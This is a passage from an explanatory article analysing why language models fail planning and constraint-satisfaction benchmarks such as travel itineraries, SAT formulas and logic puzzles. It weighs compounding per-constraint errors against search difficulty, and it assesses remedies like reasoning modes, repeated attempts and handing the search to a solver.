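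Most of the fall came from errors that GPT-5.5 made only when it had several constraints to meet. With seven constraints, it met 83.8% of them, so its error rate per constraint was about ten times its rate with only one. Multiplying these higher error rates overstates the fall. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them, which would mean meeting all six 40% of the time (0.858⁶), but it did so at least half the time.

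The 15 models together met 70.7% of single constraints, and 0.707⁸ is 6.2%, close to the observed 5.7%. This match is a coincidence, because two departures from the rule roughly cancel. The single rates fell well below 70.7%, which lowered the joint rate, while clustering and differences between models raised it by about the same amount. Testing constraints one at a time and multiplying the results would give nearly the right average but a badly wrong estimate for the best model.

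Some of the decline in the single rates may come from the prompts. Vasileva's program rejects prompts with clashes that its rules cover, but it does not write a solution for each remaining prompt. A twelve-constraint prompt could therefore contain a clash that the rules don't cover, which would make it impossible for any model to meet all twelve.

### Failures cluster in other tests too

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping only tasks that a strong model solved in at least one of eight attempts. It tested 14 models on conversations in which users set requirements for the format of the final answer. The average share of tasks on which models met every requirement fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 12.5% with three, but the rate for each individual requirement stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. This looks much more like pure multiplication than Vasileva's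 results do. However, selecting tasks this way may have helped keep the individual rate up, because it removed combinations of requirements that make each other too difficult.

Even here the fall was smaller than independence predicts. Every model did better than the product of its single-requirement success rates, by an average of 3.0 points with two requirements and 6.0 points with three, where models succeeded about twice as often as predicted. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every requirement in them hard to meet. Of the tasks they examined for this, 36.0% were solved by none of the 14 models and 3.9% were solved by all 14.

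The gap between the calculated and observed rates is wider for longer lists. In a second set of tasks, language models judged whether requirements such as keeping a certain tone were met. With 15 to 20 requirements, the tested models met about 84% of them. Multiplying each model's own rate gives an average of about 9% for meeting every requirement, but the observed rate was 28.3%. Only 24 tasks had lists that long.

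Agents that work on a computer show the same pattern. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks in which other agents supply false or outdated information. The model has to find out what is true, correct the problem and hand over the work properly. GPT-6 Astra passed every required check on 28.7% of the tasks, compared with the 13.8% expected if passing one check were independent of passing the others. All the other models also scored higher than independence would predict.

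Lai and colleagues report that failures cluster on short tasks, where one early mistake can ruin the whole task, and are almost independent on long ones. The pass rates on long tasks do not fit this very well. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.2% of the checks on long tasks. Tasks have 5.5 required checks on average, so independent failures would give a pass rate of about 5%, but the model passed 18.6% of the long tasks. Independence could explain that result only if long tasks had far fewer required checks than average.

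A few combinations do worse than the product of their individual success rates. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested 231 pairs of instructions and set aside 15 that are logically impossible. About 12% of the rest failed far more often than the rates for each instruction alone predict. The 95% interval for that share is 4.6% to 11.6%, so 12% is probably too high, but some pairs clearly interfere. Vasileva's φ could miss this interference because it measures whether two failures occur in the same answers. Two instructions can each make the other harder to follow without their failures coinciding more or less often than chance.

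### The rule applied to travel plans

DeepPlanning publishes enough detail to try the rule on itineraries. For each model, Zhang and colleagues report the share of plans that meet every wish, but only an average for the eight commonsense dimensions. That is still enough to calculate a ceiling, because differences between the dimensions can only lower the product:

highest rate under independence = (average commonsense rate)⁸ × share of plans that meet every wish

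The table applies the formula to the March 2026 scores from Zhang and colleagues. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result is 0.861⁸ × 0.803 ≈ 24%.

| Model | Highest rate under independence | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 31% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, thinking | 9% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 18.9% |

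Twenty of the 22 leaderboard entries scored above their ceilings. The other two scored 0.0%, and their ceilings also round to 0.0%.

GPT-5.2 is close enough to its ceiling that the difference could be sampling error, although the true product may be well below 31%. Opus 4.6 is far above its ceiling because its errors are concentrated in fewer plans. If both models' failures were independent, GPT-5.2 might well rank first.

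Some runs end without a complete plan, which may explain some of the clustering. Longer trips may also contribute, because they give the model more chances to fail in every dimension. And one wrong decision can break several rules. If a train arrives two hours later than the plan assumes, the next visits may overlap, and the traveller may reach a museum after closing time.

In WorldTravel, GPT-5.2's errors also seem to cluster in the same itineraries. It met 78.1% of the hard constraints, and every task has at least six. If errors were independent, 0.781⁶ = 23% of itineraries would be feasible with six constraints, and longer tasks should lower that figure, but 32.7% were feasible. The human planners' errors seem to cluster too. They met 93.5% of the hard constraints, which would make at most 67% of their itineraries feasible if errors were independent, but 77.9% were.

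Multiplying out small error rates across constraints can produce feasibility rates as low as those models get on these benchmarks. But with the error rates models actually have on full tasks, the calculation usually predicts feasibility rates that are too low.

### How a smooth decline can look like a limit

If p stays the same, pᵏ falls most at the beginning, and each further constraint costs fewer percentage points than the last. It has no plateau followed by a sudden drop. But if p itself declines slowly, the product can have both. These are GPT-5.5's single rates in Vasileva's test, with the product that independence would give:

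| Constraints | Each constraint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 98% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 92% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 67% |
| 6 | 85.8% | 40% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 2% |

The product falls by only 6 points from one constraint to two, but by 27 from four to six. The single rates don't change suddenly at four constraints, but someone who saw only the product might conclude that the model can handle only about four.

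Multiplying small error rates could produce the apparent limit of ten constraints in WorldTravel. Eight constraints, each met 89% of the time, give a feasibility rate of 39%, and ten, each met 82% of the time, give 14%. A 7-point decline in the rate for each constraint would therefore be enough to produce roughly the drop that GPT-5.2 showed.

A pass mark can create a limit even when the success rate for each constraint stays the same. If that rate is 93%, the joint rate is 52% with nine constraints and 48% with ten, so a model that must score above 50% to count as reliable has a limit of nine. Vasileva reports a limit of this kind for each model, defined as the point where the joint rate drops below 50%. It is 7 for GPT-5.5 and at most 3 for 12 of the 15 models. The fitted curve for the joint rate declines smoothly from the first constraint onwards, although Vasileva calls the collapse a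 phase transition.

### When constraints share decisions

The multiplication rule treats each constraint as a separate attempt that can succeed or fail. But one decision in a plan often determines whether several constraints are met, and there may be no decision that satisfies them all.

The unsolvable version of the museum and tower day, in which the visitor has to reach the station on foot by 16:15, shows how badly the rule can then fail:

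| Museum | Tower | Time for both visits? | Time for lunch? | At the station by 16:15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10:00 | no | yes | yes |
| 10:00 | 13:00 | yes | no | yes |
| 14:00 | 10:00 | yes | yes | no |
| 14:00 | 13:00 | no | no | no |

A planner that chose among the four at random would meet each constraint half the time. The product rule predicts a feasible plan one time in eight, but no feasible plan exists.

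The pairwise correlations don't reveal this problem. Any two of the constraints hold together in exactly one of the four rows, as independence predicts, so φ is zero for every pair. The conflict appears only when all three apply, and multiplying the single rates then predicts some successes even though none are possible. If the visitor had fifteen more minutes, until 16:30, every row would meet the station deadline and the third row would be feasible. The feasibility rate would then be one in four, exactly the product of the single rates.

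## Why is a plan harder to find when constraints interact?

A second explanation for falling feasibility rates is that interacting constraints make a valid plan harder to find. Multiplying error rates shows how small mistakes spoil a plan, but it leaves out this difficulty. Each constraint removes some of the possible plans, so valid plans become rarer. An early choice can also rule out every valid plan long before anything looks wrong.

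### Crossing out and going back

Planning programs rely on two basic techniques, and the day with the museum and the tower is small enough to show both. Constraint propagation uses one constraint at a time to cross out options that cannot work, and continues for as long as one deletion leads to another:

1. Lunch rules out the 13:00 tower slot. Only the 10:00 tower slot is left.
2. A 10:00 tower visit clashes with a 10:00 museum visit. Only the 14:00 museum slot is left.
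3. The tower visit ends at 11:00 and the museum visit starts at 14:00, so lunch can start at any time from 12:00 to 12:30.

This leads to the only feasible combination without a single guess.

*G-RRM* (2026), a paper on Sudoku solvers, describes backtracking as making one choice at a time, checking the constraints, and undoing the most recent choice when no option is left. In the example, a planner that starts with the museum at 10:00 finds that the tower fits only at 13:00, and then that lunch fits nowhere. It undoes the tower booking but has no other slot to try, so it undoes the museum booking too, moves the museum to 14:00 and finds the solution. If a solution exists, backtracking eventually finds it, because it tries every possibility that it has not ruled out.

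Propagation alone is sometimes not enough. Suppose three visits can each start at 10:00 or 14:00, and no two can overlap. Any two visits fit together, so checking one pair at a time rules out no start times, but two slots cannot hold all three. The planner has to guess that the first visit is at 10:00 before it can see that the other two must both be at 14:00 and would overlap.

Searching for a plan takes longer when mistakes show up late. If a wrong first choice causes a conflict only after ten more two-way choices, a simple backtracking program may try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those ten before it reconsiders the first. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) describe in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* how modern solvers avoid much of this work. After a conflict, the solver identifies which choices caused it, adds a constraint that rules out that combination, and returns directly to the choice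 responsible.

A language model that answers directly writes its plan from start to finish, so it cannot change a 10:00 museum booking once it has written it. A reasoning model can first try alternatives in its chain of thought, but it has to detect each dead end, undo the right choice and keep track of which other choices still stand.

### How quickly the solutions run out

Random satisfiability problems show how fast solutions disappear as constraints are added. In 3-SAT, the most studied kind, each variable is true or false, and each constraint, called a clause, forbids one of the eight possible combinations of three variables. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turns this into ordering food for a group. Jay, who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, is satisfied unless the group orders pie and neither of the other two dishes.

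A random order therefore satisfies each person with probability 7/8. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, gives the general formula, which for 3-SAT becomes:

average number of solutions = 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

Here n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses. This is the multiplication rule again, applied to plans chosen blindly. With 30 variables, there are about a billion combinations to start with:

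| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 20 million |
| 60 | 2 | 356,000 |
| 90 | 3 | 6,500 |
| 120 | 4 | 118 |
| 150 | 5 | 2 |

In large problems, the chance that any solution exists drops abruptly from almost 1 to almost 0 at a certain ratio of clauses to variables. In 2026, Carenini gave the first proof that this ratio settles at a fixed value for each clause size, and OpenAI gave the second, which Gamarnik explains. For 3-SAT, a method from physics predicts a threshold of about 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that the true value is no higher than 4.268.

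The average number of solutions stays above one up to a ratio of about 5.19. Between the two ratios the average is misleading, because a few problems with very many solutions pull it up while nearly all the others have none.

Gamarnik's account of the proof also explains why one more constraint can suddenly make a problem impossible. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every remaining solution. A new clause removes the last solutions only if all three of its variables are frozen at the values it forbids, so:

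chance that the next random clause leaves no solution = (frozen variables ÷ (2 × all variables))³

This chance is 1.6% with 15 of 30 variables frozen and 12.5% with all 30 frozen. In the museum example, both visits are frozen, so a visitor on foot has no feasible plan if the train leaves 15 minutes earlier. Lunch still has some slack, so a plan would still be feasible if the restaurant could seat the visitor only at 12:15.

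### More constraints can make a problem easier

The hardest random problems are near the threshold. When Zhang, Chen and Chen ran an ordinary solver on formulas with 75 variables, the number of guesses it needed peaked at a ratio of about 4.26 and was much lower on either side. With few constraints, almost any series of choices leads to a solution. With many, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the solver can quickly rule out whole groups of combinations. In between, solutions are rare and the solver takes a long time to discover that a choice was wrong.

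The number of constraints alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a plan is to find. A formula with 128 clauses is about as hard as possible if it has 30 variables but easy if it has 100. In travel planning, each extra stop adds choices as well as constraints, so a longer trip isn't necessarily more tightly constrained. Adding a constraint to the same trip may even help by settling a choice early. That would fit TravelEval's odd result that models did worst at the middle level of difficulty, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

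Difficulty also depends on the kind of constraint. In 2-SAT, each clause involves only two variables, and the threshold is at one clause per variable. But a solver can quickly handle even problems at the threshold, because making one half of a clause false forces the other half to be true. Each choice forces a chain of others, and the solver only needs to check whether any chain contradicts itself.

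### Language models on 3-SAT

Hazra and colleagues gave five models about 5,000 random formulas. Accuracy was high at low and high ratios, but for most models it fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was the exception and did better on the hard problems than the others did on the easy ones. The problems had at most 10 variables, so a program could have solved each one by trying at most 1,024 combinations.

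The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back, while R1 worked out what its choices implied, backtracked, and often identified the choice that had caused a conflict. R1 also made mistakes that a solver would not make, such as checking 47 of 48 clauses or treating a choice as still in force after undoing it. Sometimes it stopped before finishing the search and declared a solvable problem impossible.

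The high accuracy at high ratios is weaker evidence. Almost all of those formulas have no solution, so a model can score well by guessing that a long list of clauses has no solution, as Hazra and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang, Chen and Chen avoided this problem by testing pairs of formulas, one solvable and one not, that differ by one small edit. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero even though it is right about half the formulas.

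GPT-5 judged 79% of the pairs correctly at 25 variables and 35% at 50. The 35% figure is very uncertain because only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished before the time limit. It probably covers only the finished runs, since counting unfinished ones as wrong would have given a score of about 20% or lower. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models can probably handle larger formulas.

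GPT-5 performed well on 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. This suggests that its trouble with 3-SAT comes from searching for a solution rather than from reading 50 variables or understanding clauses. However, 2-SAT formulas near their threshold also have far fewer clauses, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of search from that of formula length.

Zhang, Chen and Chen found no peak near the threshold in the number of guesses that models reported making, and they conclude that the models do not search as a solver does. But a model's own count of its guesses is a poor measure of how much work it did. Hazra and colleagues instead measured the length of R1's reasoning and found that it increased on the hard problems.

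### Logic puzzles, with and without a solver

Logic-grid puzzles are closer to everyday planning because they state their constraints in words. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, each puzzle has a row of houses, and clues such as "the tea drinker lives in House 3" determine who lives where, what they drink and so on. The number of possible arrangements is:

arrangements = (houses!)^(attributes)

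Three houses with three attributes allow 6³ = 216 arrangements, and six houses with six attributes allow about 10¹⁷.

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, used the same puzzles to separate reading the clues from searching for a solution. In the first test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had to solve the puzzles alone. In the second, it only translated the clues into formal constraints, and a solver searched for the solution.

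| Model | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 98.4% | 71.1% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B with a solver | 95.0% | 93.9% | 82.0% | 47.5% |

The first three rows are results from early 2025, and o1's scores are the best of three runs. In the two Qwen rows, the solver did not improve the score on the smallest puzzles, where there is little to search, but raised it by 75 points on puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ arrangements. Difficulty with the search therefore caused most of the decline in Qwen's score up to that size.

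The score with the solver also fell, to 47.5% on the largest puzzles. The solver does not make search errors, so the remaining failures came from the model's translation of the clues. Small error rates compound as clues are added. If a puzzle has 18 clues and the model translates each correctly 96% of the time, it gets all of them right in only 48% of puzzles. Both explanations apply to the same model and puzzles.

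Qwen's 0% may understate its ability, because Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). OpenAI's o1-preview averaged more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning on these puzzles. In *Logic.py* (2025), a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a similar gain, solving 24.9% of the puzzles alone and 91.4% with a solver.

Lin and colleagues also directly measured how much search each puzzle required, by counting how often a solver reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. Most models struggled with puzzles that caused more than 20 of these conflicts. Up to 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict, but its reasoning stopped getting longer beyond about 30.

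Newer models also search more on such puzzles. *SMTrap* (2026) examined DeepSeek-v4-pro's reasoning on logic-grid puzzles and Sudoku. On puzzles with more solver conflicts, the model generally checked more constraints, met more contradictions and revised more choices, in much the same proportions.

### What WorldTravel's experiments rule out

Planning a trip also requires looking things up, so a model can fail before it starts to plan. *WorldTravel* changed one part of the task at a time to find out where models fail. The table shows how much each change affected the feasibility rate, in percentage points.

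| Change | Tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Doubao-1.8-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply all times and opening hours as a list | 30 | 0 | +3.3 | +3.3 | −10.0 |
| Ignore soft constraints | 150 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +2.7 | +9.3 |
| Show screenshots instead of text | 150 | −13.3 | −14.0 | −6.7 | −4.7 |

The 30 tasks are those with the most fixed-time bookings, and GPT-5.2's rate on them stayed at 36.67% with the list. The other four models broke a smaller share of hard constraints when they had the list, by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the five models together produced 26 feasible plans with it and 27 without it.

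Telling the models to ignore prices and hotel choice raised GPT-5.2's feasibility rate by 0.66 points, or one task, but took Doubao-1.8-Pro from 13 feasible plans to 27. *WorldTravel* concludes that soft constraints have little effect on feasibility, which fits the GPT-5.2 result but not the Doubao-1.8-Pro one.

The drop with screenshots shows that reading web pages is a separate difficulty, but most of GPT-5.2's plans failed even with text. These experiments are good evidence that GPT-5.2 fails at the planning itself, but they don't show why, because a model that searches badly and one that makes occasional arithmetic mistakes would both fail even with perfect information.

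*WorldTravel* attributes the difficulty to tight coupling, although GPT-5.2 did no worse on the 30 tightly coupled tasks than on the whole benchmark. Propagation may explain this result. If a museum has only one available slot, the model has no time to choose and the options for everything else narrow immediately, whereas a visit with five possible slots gives the model more chances to choose badly.

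The results by type of constraint are also hard to interpret. On average, seven models met all the entry times and opening hours in 27% of the text-only tasks, all the minimum visit lengths in 42%, and all the early-arrival requirements in 40%. Search should matter most for entry times, because a model can often meet the other two requirements by allowing more time, while an entry slot may force it to rearrange the day. But in one example, a model planned a morning visit to an exhibition with tours only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. It may have run out of workable options, or it may have ignored the tour times.

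### ConstraintBench: from 85% to under 1%

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of business problem, with 20 tasks of each kind. Each request contained all the facts, and six models answered without a solver. A program checked every constraint, and a solver had already found the best possible answer to each task.

The optimality gap measures how much worse a feasible answer is than the best one. When the aim is to minimize cost:

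gap = (cost of the answer − lowest possible cost) ÷ lowest possible cost

An answer counts as optimal if it is feasible and its gap is below 0.1%.

| Kind of problem | Feasible | Optimal | Median gap of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
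| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% |

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave a feasible answer to 65.0% of the tasks and an optimal one to 30.5%. Its feasible answers were on average 95.2% as good as the optimal ones, so Tso and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding a feasible answer.

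In facility location, satisfying the constraints is easier than minimising cost. The model decides which distribution centres to open and which customers each one serves. Opening inexpensive centres and assigning customers to the nearest one usually satisfies the constraints, but finding the cheapest plan requires comparing many combinations of centres. None of the 102 feasible answers was optimal, and a typical one cost 9.41% more than necessary.

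Job-shop scheduling, which assigns operations to machines in a required order, has long chains of dependent decisions, yet its feasibility rate is close to that of production mix, where the constraints hardly interact. This is probably because the goal is to finish as early as possible, not by a deadline. If two operations clash, the model can move one later, so few choices leave it without a feasible plan even though the constraints interact. In the museum example, the model can't fix a clash this way because of the train.

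The two hardest kinds of problem are poor evidence that the difficulty lies in search. In project planning, the models gave activities too little time in nearly every task. Tso and colleagues attribute this to the models misunderstanding durations. Since all six models made this error, the wording of the tasks may also have contributed, for example if it was unclear whether a three-day job that starts on day 2 ends on day 4 or day 5.

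Crew assignment divides workers' hours among tasks, and only one of 120 answers was feasible. When hours can take any value and all the constraints are linear, a solver can find the best answer efficiently without trying combinations one by one. The models made 38 different types of error, and Tso and colleagues suspect that they did not understand the problem's structure.

Without these two kinds, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility rate would be 80.6%. In many of the bin-packing errors, models put items in bins that did not exist, which isn't a failure of search either. Time windows in vehicle routing are more likely to make the search itself harder, since one late delivery can force a change to the whole route.

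The range from 85.0% to 0.8% suggests that the kind of constraint can matter more than the number. But Tso and colleagues do not compare the kinds at equal numbers of constraints, so the table does not prove this. *ASP-Bench* (2026) offers some support. Its agent translated problems into logic programs, and the number of attempts it needed did not depend significantly on how many kinds of reasoning a problem combined. One grid puzzle took an average of 17.2 attempts, while a chess problem that also combined several kinds took 3.7.

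### Telling search apart from multiplied errors

A sudden drop in the success rate does not prove that search is the cause. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually.

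A model's accuracy can collapse on larger puzzles even if its reasoning is equally reliable at every size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple recipe gives every move, so the player doesn't need to search, but n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 13% with eleven.

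The two explanations make different predictions in other tests:

| Test | If small errors multiply | If search is the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the number of constraints and reduce the number of solutions | no change | the rate falls |
| Add a constraint that settles a choice early | the rate falls slightly | the rate may rise |
| Let a solver do the search | the fall remains | the fall disappears |
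| Lengthen a task that has a known recipe | the rate falls | little change |

The solver test produced the clearest result, and it supports both explanations. Hazra and colleagues ran something close to the first test. Most of the models they tested did better on formulas with more solutions, even when the formulas were about equally hard for a solver. But blind guessing would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that those models were searching. R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions, which is what we would expect if it searched a small problem thoroughly.

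A good test for travel plans would use pairs of tasks with the same stops and constraints. In one version of the museum day, the restaurant serves until 14:00, so a planner that books the earliest museum slot has to change it later. In the other, the restaurant serves until 15:30, so lunch can follow the tower and the earliest museum slot works too.

Both versions have five constraints and the same three stops, but the first has one workable combination of visits and the second has two. If a model made errors at a fixed rate per constraint, it would find feasible plans equally often on both. If it found them less often on the first version, the difference would measure how much the difficulty of search lowers the rate. *WorldTravel* already creates its tasks by blocking time slots on web pages, so changing a single opening time could produce such a pair.

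## What raises the feasibility rate?

If plans fail because small errors multiply across constraints, a remedy has to make the model more reliable on each constraint. If they fail because the search is difficult, the remedy has to let the model try more alternatives or give the search to a program that does it better. Reasoning before answering can help in both ways, and it accounts for some of the largest gains measured from changing a single setting.

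### Thinking on and off

Masud and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on the 1,000 BANGLAPLAN problems twice, once with thinking off and once with thinking on. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same both times.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all problems | 30.9% | 80.3% |
| Correct plans, solvable problems | 19.5% | 76.9% |
| Solvable problems wrongly called unsolvable | 41.0% | 2.0% |
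| Answers in the wrong format, all problems | 0.0% | 5.8% |

Thinking almost quadrupled the share of correct plans. This share measures planning better than overall accuracy does, because without thinking the model labeled nearly half of all the problems unsolvable, and more than half of its right answers came from problems that happened to be unsolvable. Using a larger model helped much less. With thinking off, the share of solvable problems for which the model found a correct plan was only 15 percentage points higher for the 27-billion-parameter version than for the 2-billion-parameter version.

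Thinking raised the share of correct plans by 54 points on the easy problems and by 52 points on the hard ones. With or without it, the share fell by about 30 points from easy to hard as constraints were added.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort usually helps less than turning reasoning on. *PlanningBench* (2026) generates planning tasks and checks each plan against a list of requirements. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 58.1% of the tasks at medium reasoning effort and in 63.2% at extra-high effort. The share of individual requirements it missed fell from 10.0% to 7.7%.

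Extra reasoning effort helped more in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. Answering directly, GPT-5.2 solved 9.3% of the puzzles at medium effort, 20.7% at high effort and 27.0% at extra-high effort. In an agentic mode, where the model works through a puzzle over many steps, the rates were 23.3%, 36.7% and 56.0%. Most of the published agentic scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so those runs may have covered only about 30 puzzles. Solving such puzzles is almost entirely a matter of search, which could be why extra reasoning helps more there.

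### One pair of Kimi models

*TREK* concludes the opposite, that more deliberation does not measurably help. Its evidence is that Kimi-K2-Thinking produced feasible plans less often than Kimi-K2.5, a model from the same company (6.6% against 17.1%), and more often left out something the request named or required (42.6% of plans against 19.3%). *TREK* suggests that long reasoning makes it harder for a model to follow strict rules for using tools.

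This pair is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the models differ in other ways. Kimi-K2.5 is a newer version with different training, and it too can reason before it answers. *TREK* acknowledges that this is a comparison across versions, not a controlled test. The thinking model also used fewer tokens per task (68,000 against 92,000), so the comparison does not test the effect of extra computation.

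*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, includes one that tested ten agents on general tasks and found that neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved their results. That paper argues that extra reasoning stops helping when an agent's record of the task has grown too long to use well. This may limit what a reasoning agent gains from reasoning longer, but it doesn't justify turning reasoning off. Even in DeepPlanning's travel tasks, which can take hundreds of searches, GPT-5.2 produced almost no feasible plans without reasoning.

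### Five attempts that fail together

Changing the prompt or asking again is simpler. Vasileva tried three such remedies, each on three models, using the short writing tasks with up to twelve constraints.

The first remedy was to tell the model to plan before writing. A control prompt omitted this instruction but allowed answers of the same length. With eight constraints, the fitted curves give a per-constraint rate of 63.9% with the planning instruction and 64.0% without it. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the instruction, as its success rate dropped below 50% at seven constraints instead of eight. Two of the models followed the instruction every time, so noncompliance cannot explain the result. Reasoning models may gain little from being told to plan because they already plan in their chain of thought.

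Allowing longer answers, as the control prompt did, was enough to move the point at which DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate dropped below 50% from three constraints to five. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second among the 15 models when its limit went from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. A model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning fails however well it handles the constraints, and a user can fix this by raising the limit.

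The second remedy was self-correction, in which the model had to check and revise its own answer. This raised the rate of meeting every constraint by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third gave each model five attempts and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. If attempts on a prompt were independent, and each succeeded with probability p, the result would be:

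chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would then reach 83% with five attempts, a gain of 53 points. Vasileva's calculations predict gains of 51 to 54 points for the three models, but their largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points.

The formula is wrong because p varies between prompts. Suppose a model always succeeds on 15% of the prompts, never succeeds on 40%, and succeeds one time in three on the other 45%. A single attempt still works 30% of the time (15 + 45 ÷ 3), but at least one of five attempts works only 54% of the time. The 24-point gain comes entirely from the prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds.

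The five answers almost always had different wording, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. A travel planner could easily do the same. If it always starts with the earliest slot, all five of its plans for the day with the museum and the tower will book the museum for 10:00. The plans might name different restaurants, but all five would fail because they leave no time to eat.

Even the smaller gain requires a checker that can pick out the successful attempt. Vasileva has a program that does this without error. In the study of ten agents, the agents could not reliably identify which of their own attempts had worked, so a traveller with five itineraries might be no better off than with one.

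### Handing the search to a solver

A solver does not have the planner's bad habit, because it searches systematically. A language model can supply the formal constraints that it needs:

1. The model reads the request and lists the constraints in it.
2. It looks up the facts that the constraints depend on, such as entry times and prices.
3. It writes the constraints as code for the solver.
4. The solver searches for values that satisfy all of them.
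5. A program turns those values back into an itinerary.

For the museum example, let m, t and l be the starting times of the museum visit, the tower visit and lunch, in hours after midnight. Including a half-hour walk for each stop, the museum takes 2.5 hours and the tower and lunch take 1.5 hours each.

| In words | For the solver |
|---|---|
| The museum has entries at 10:00 and 14:00 | m = 10 or m = 14 |
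| The tower has entries at 10:00 and 13:00 | t = 10 or t = 13 |
| Lunch lasts an hour and falls between 12:00 and 14:00 | 12 ≤ l ≤ 13 |
| The museum and the tower do not clash | m + 2.5 ≤ t or t + 1.5 ≤ m |
| The tower and lunch do not clash | t + 1.5 ≤ l or l + 1.5 ≤ t |
| The museum and lunch do not clash | m + 2.5 ≤ l or l + 1.5 ≤ m |
| The visitor reaches the station by 16:30 | m + 2.5 ≤ 16.5, t + 1.5 ≤ 16.5 and l + 1.5 ≤ 16.5 |

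The only solution has t = 10, m = 14 and l between 12 and 12.5, which is the feasible day from the first section. A budget would add one more line, with the prices on one side and 60 on the other.

Suppose the model leaves out the walking times and writes 2 instead of 2.5 and 1 instead of 1.5. The values m = 10, l = 12 and t = 13 then satisfy every formula, so the solver may return a plan in which the visitor leaves the museum at noon and starts lunch at noon in a restaurant half an hour away. A constraint that is too strict can make the solver reject a good plan. If the model writes "before 16:30" instead of "by 16:30", the solver rejects the only feasible day, because the visitor arrives at exactly 16:30. The solver works correctly in both cases, but its guarantee covers only the constraints in the code, and the model may have mistranslated what the visitor asked for.

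*SokoBench* (2026) leaves less room for such mistakes. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. People wrote and checked the general rules in advance, so the model only had to describe the particular puzzle. One program checked whether the description was well formed and returned the result to the model, and an ordinary planning program then solved the puzzle. But a well-formed description can still put a box on the wrong square, and the procedure was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

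### From 97% to 37%

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of translation to TravelPlanner in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. Their system extracts the constraints from each request and writes them as code for a solver that handles logic and arithmetic together. It succeeded on 97% of requests, according to a review by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*.

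Albayaydh and colleagues instead give about 65% for the same paper. They attribute that result to reasoning models combined with verifiers and critics, which sounds more like a system that proposes plans and has them checked. The 65% may therefore belong to a different paper. Both figures are much higher than the first results on TravelPlanner.

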